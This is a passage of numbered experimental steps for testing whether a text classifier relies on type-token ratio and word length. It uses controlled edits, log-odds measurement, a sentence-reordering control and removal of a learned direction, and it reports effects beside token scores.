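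4. Edit about a hundred texts with the four-version design for TTR and with matched synonyms for word length. Use changes about as large as the real difference between the classes, and record log odds, since a confident classifier's probabilities hardly move. Reorder the sentences of the same texts as a control.
5. If the edits have a consistent effect and the network is accessible, use the edited pairs to find a direction for the property. Remove it and repeat the edits.
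6. Report the effect beside the largest token scores in the same units, for example "raising TTR by 0.05 lowers the score by 0.4, and deleting 'barcelona' lowers it by 0.5".
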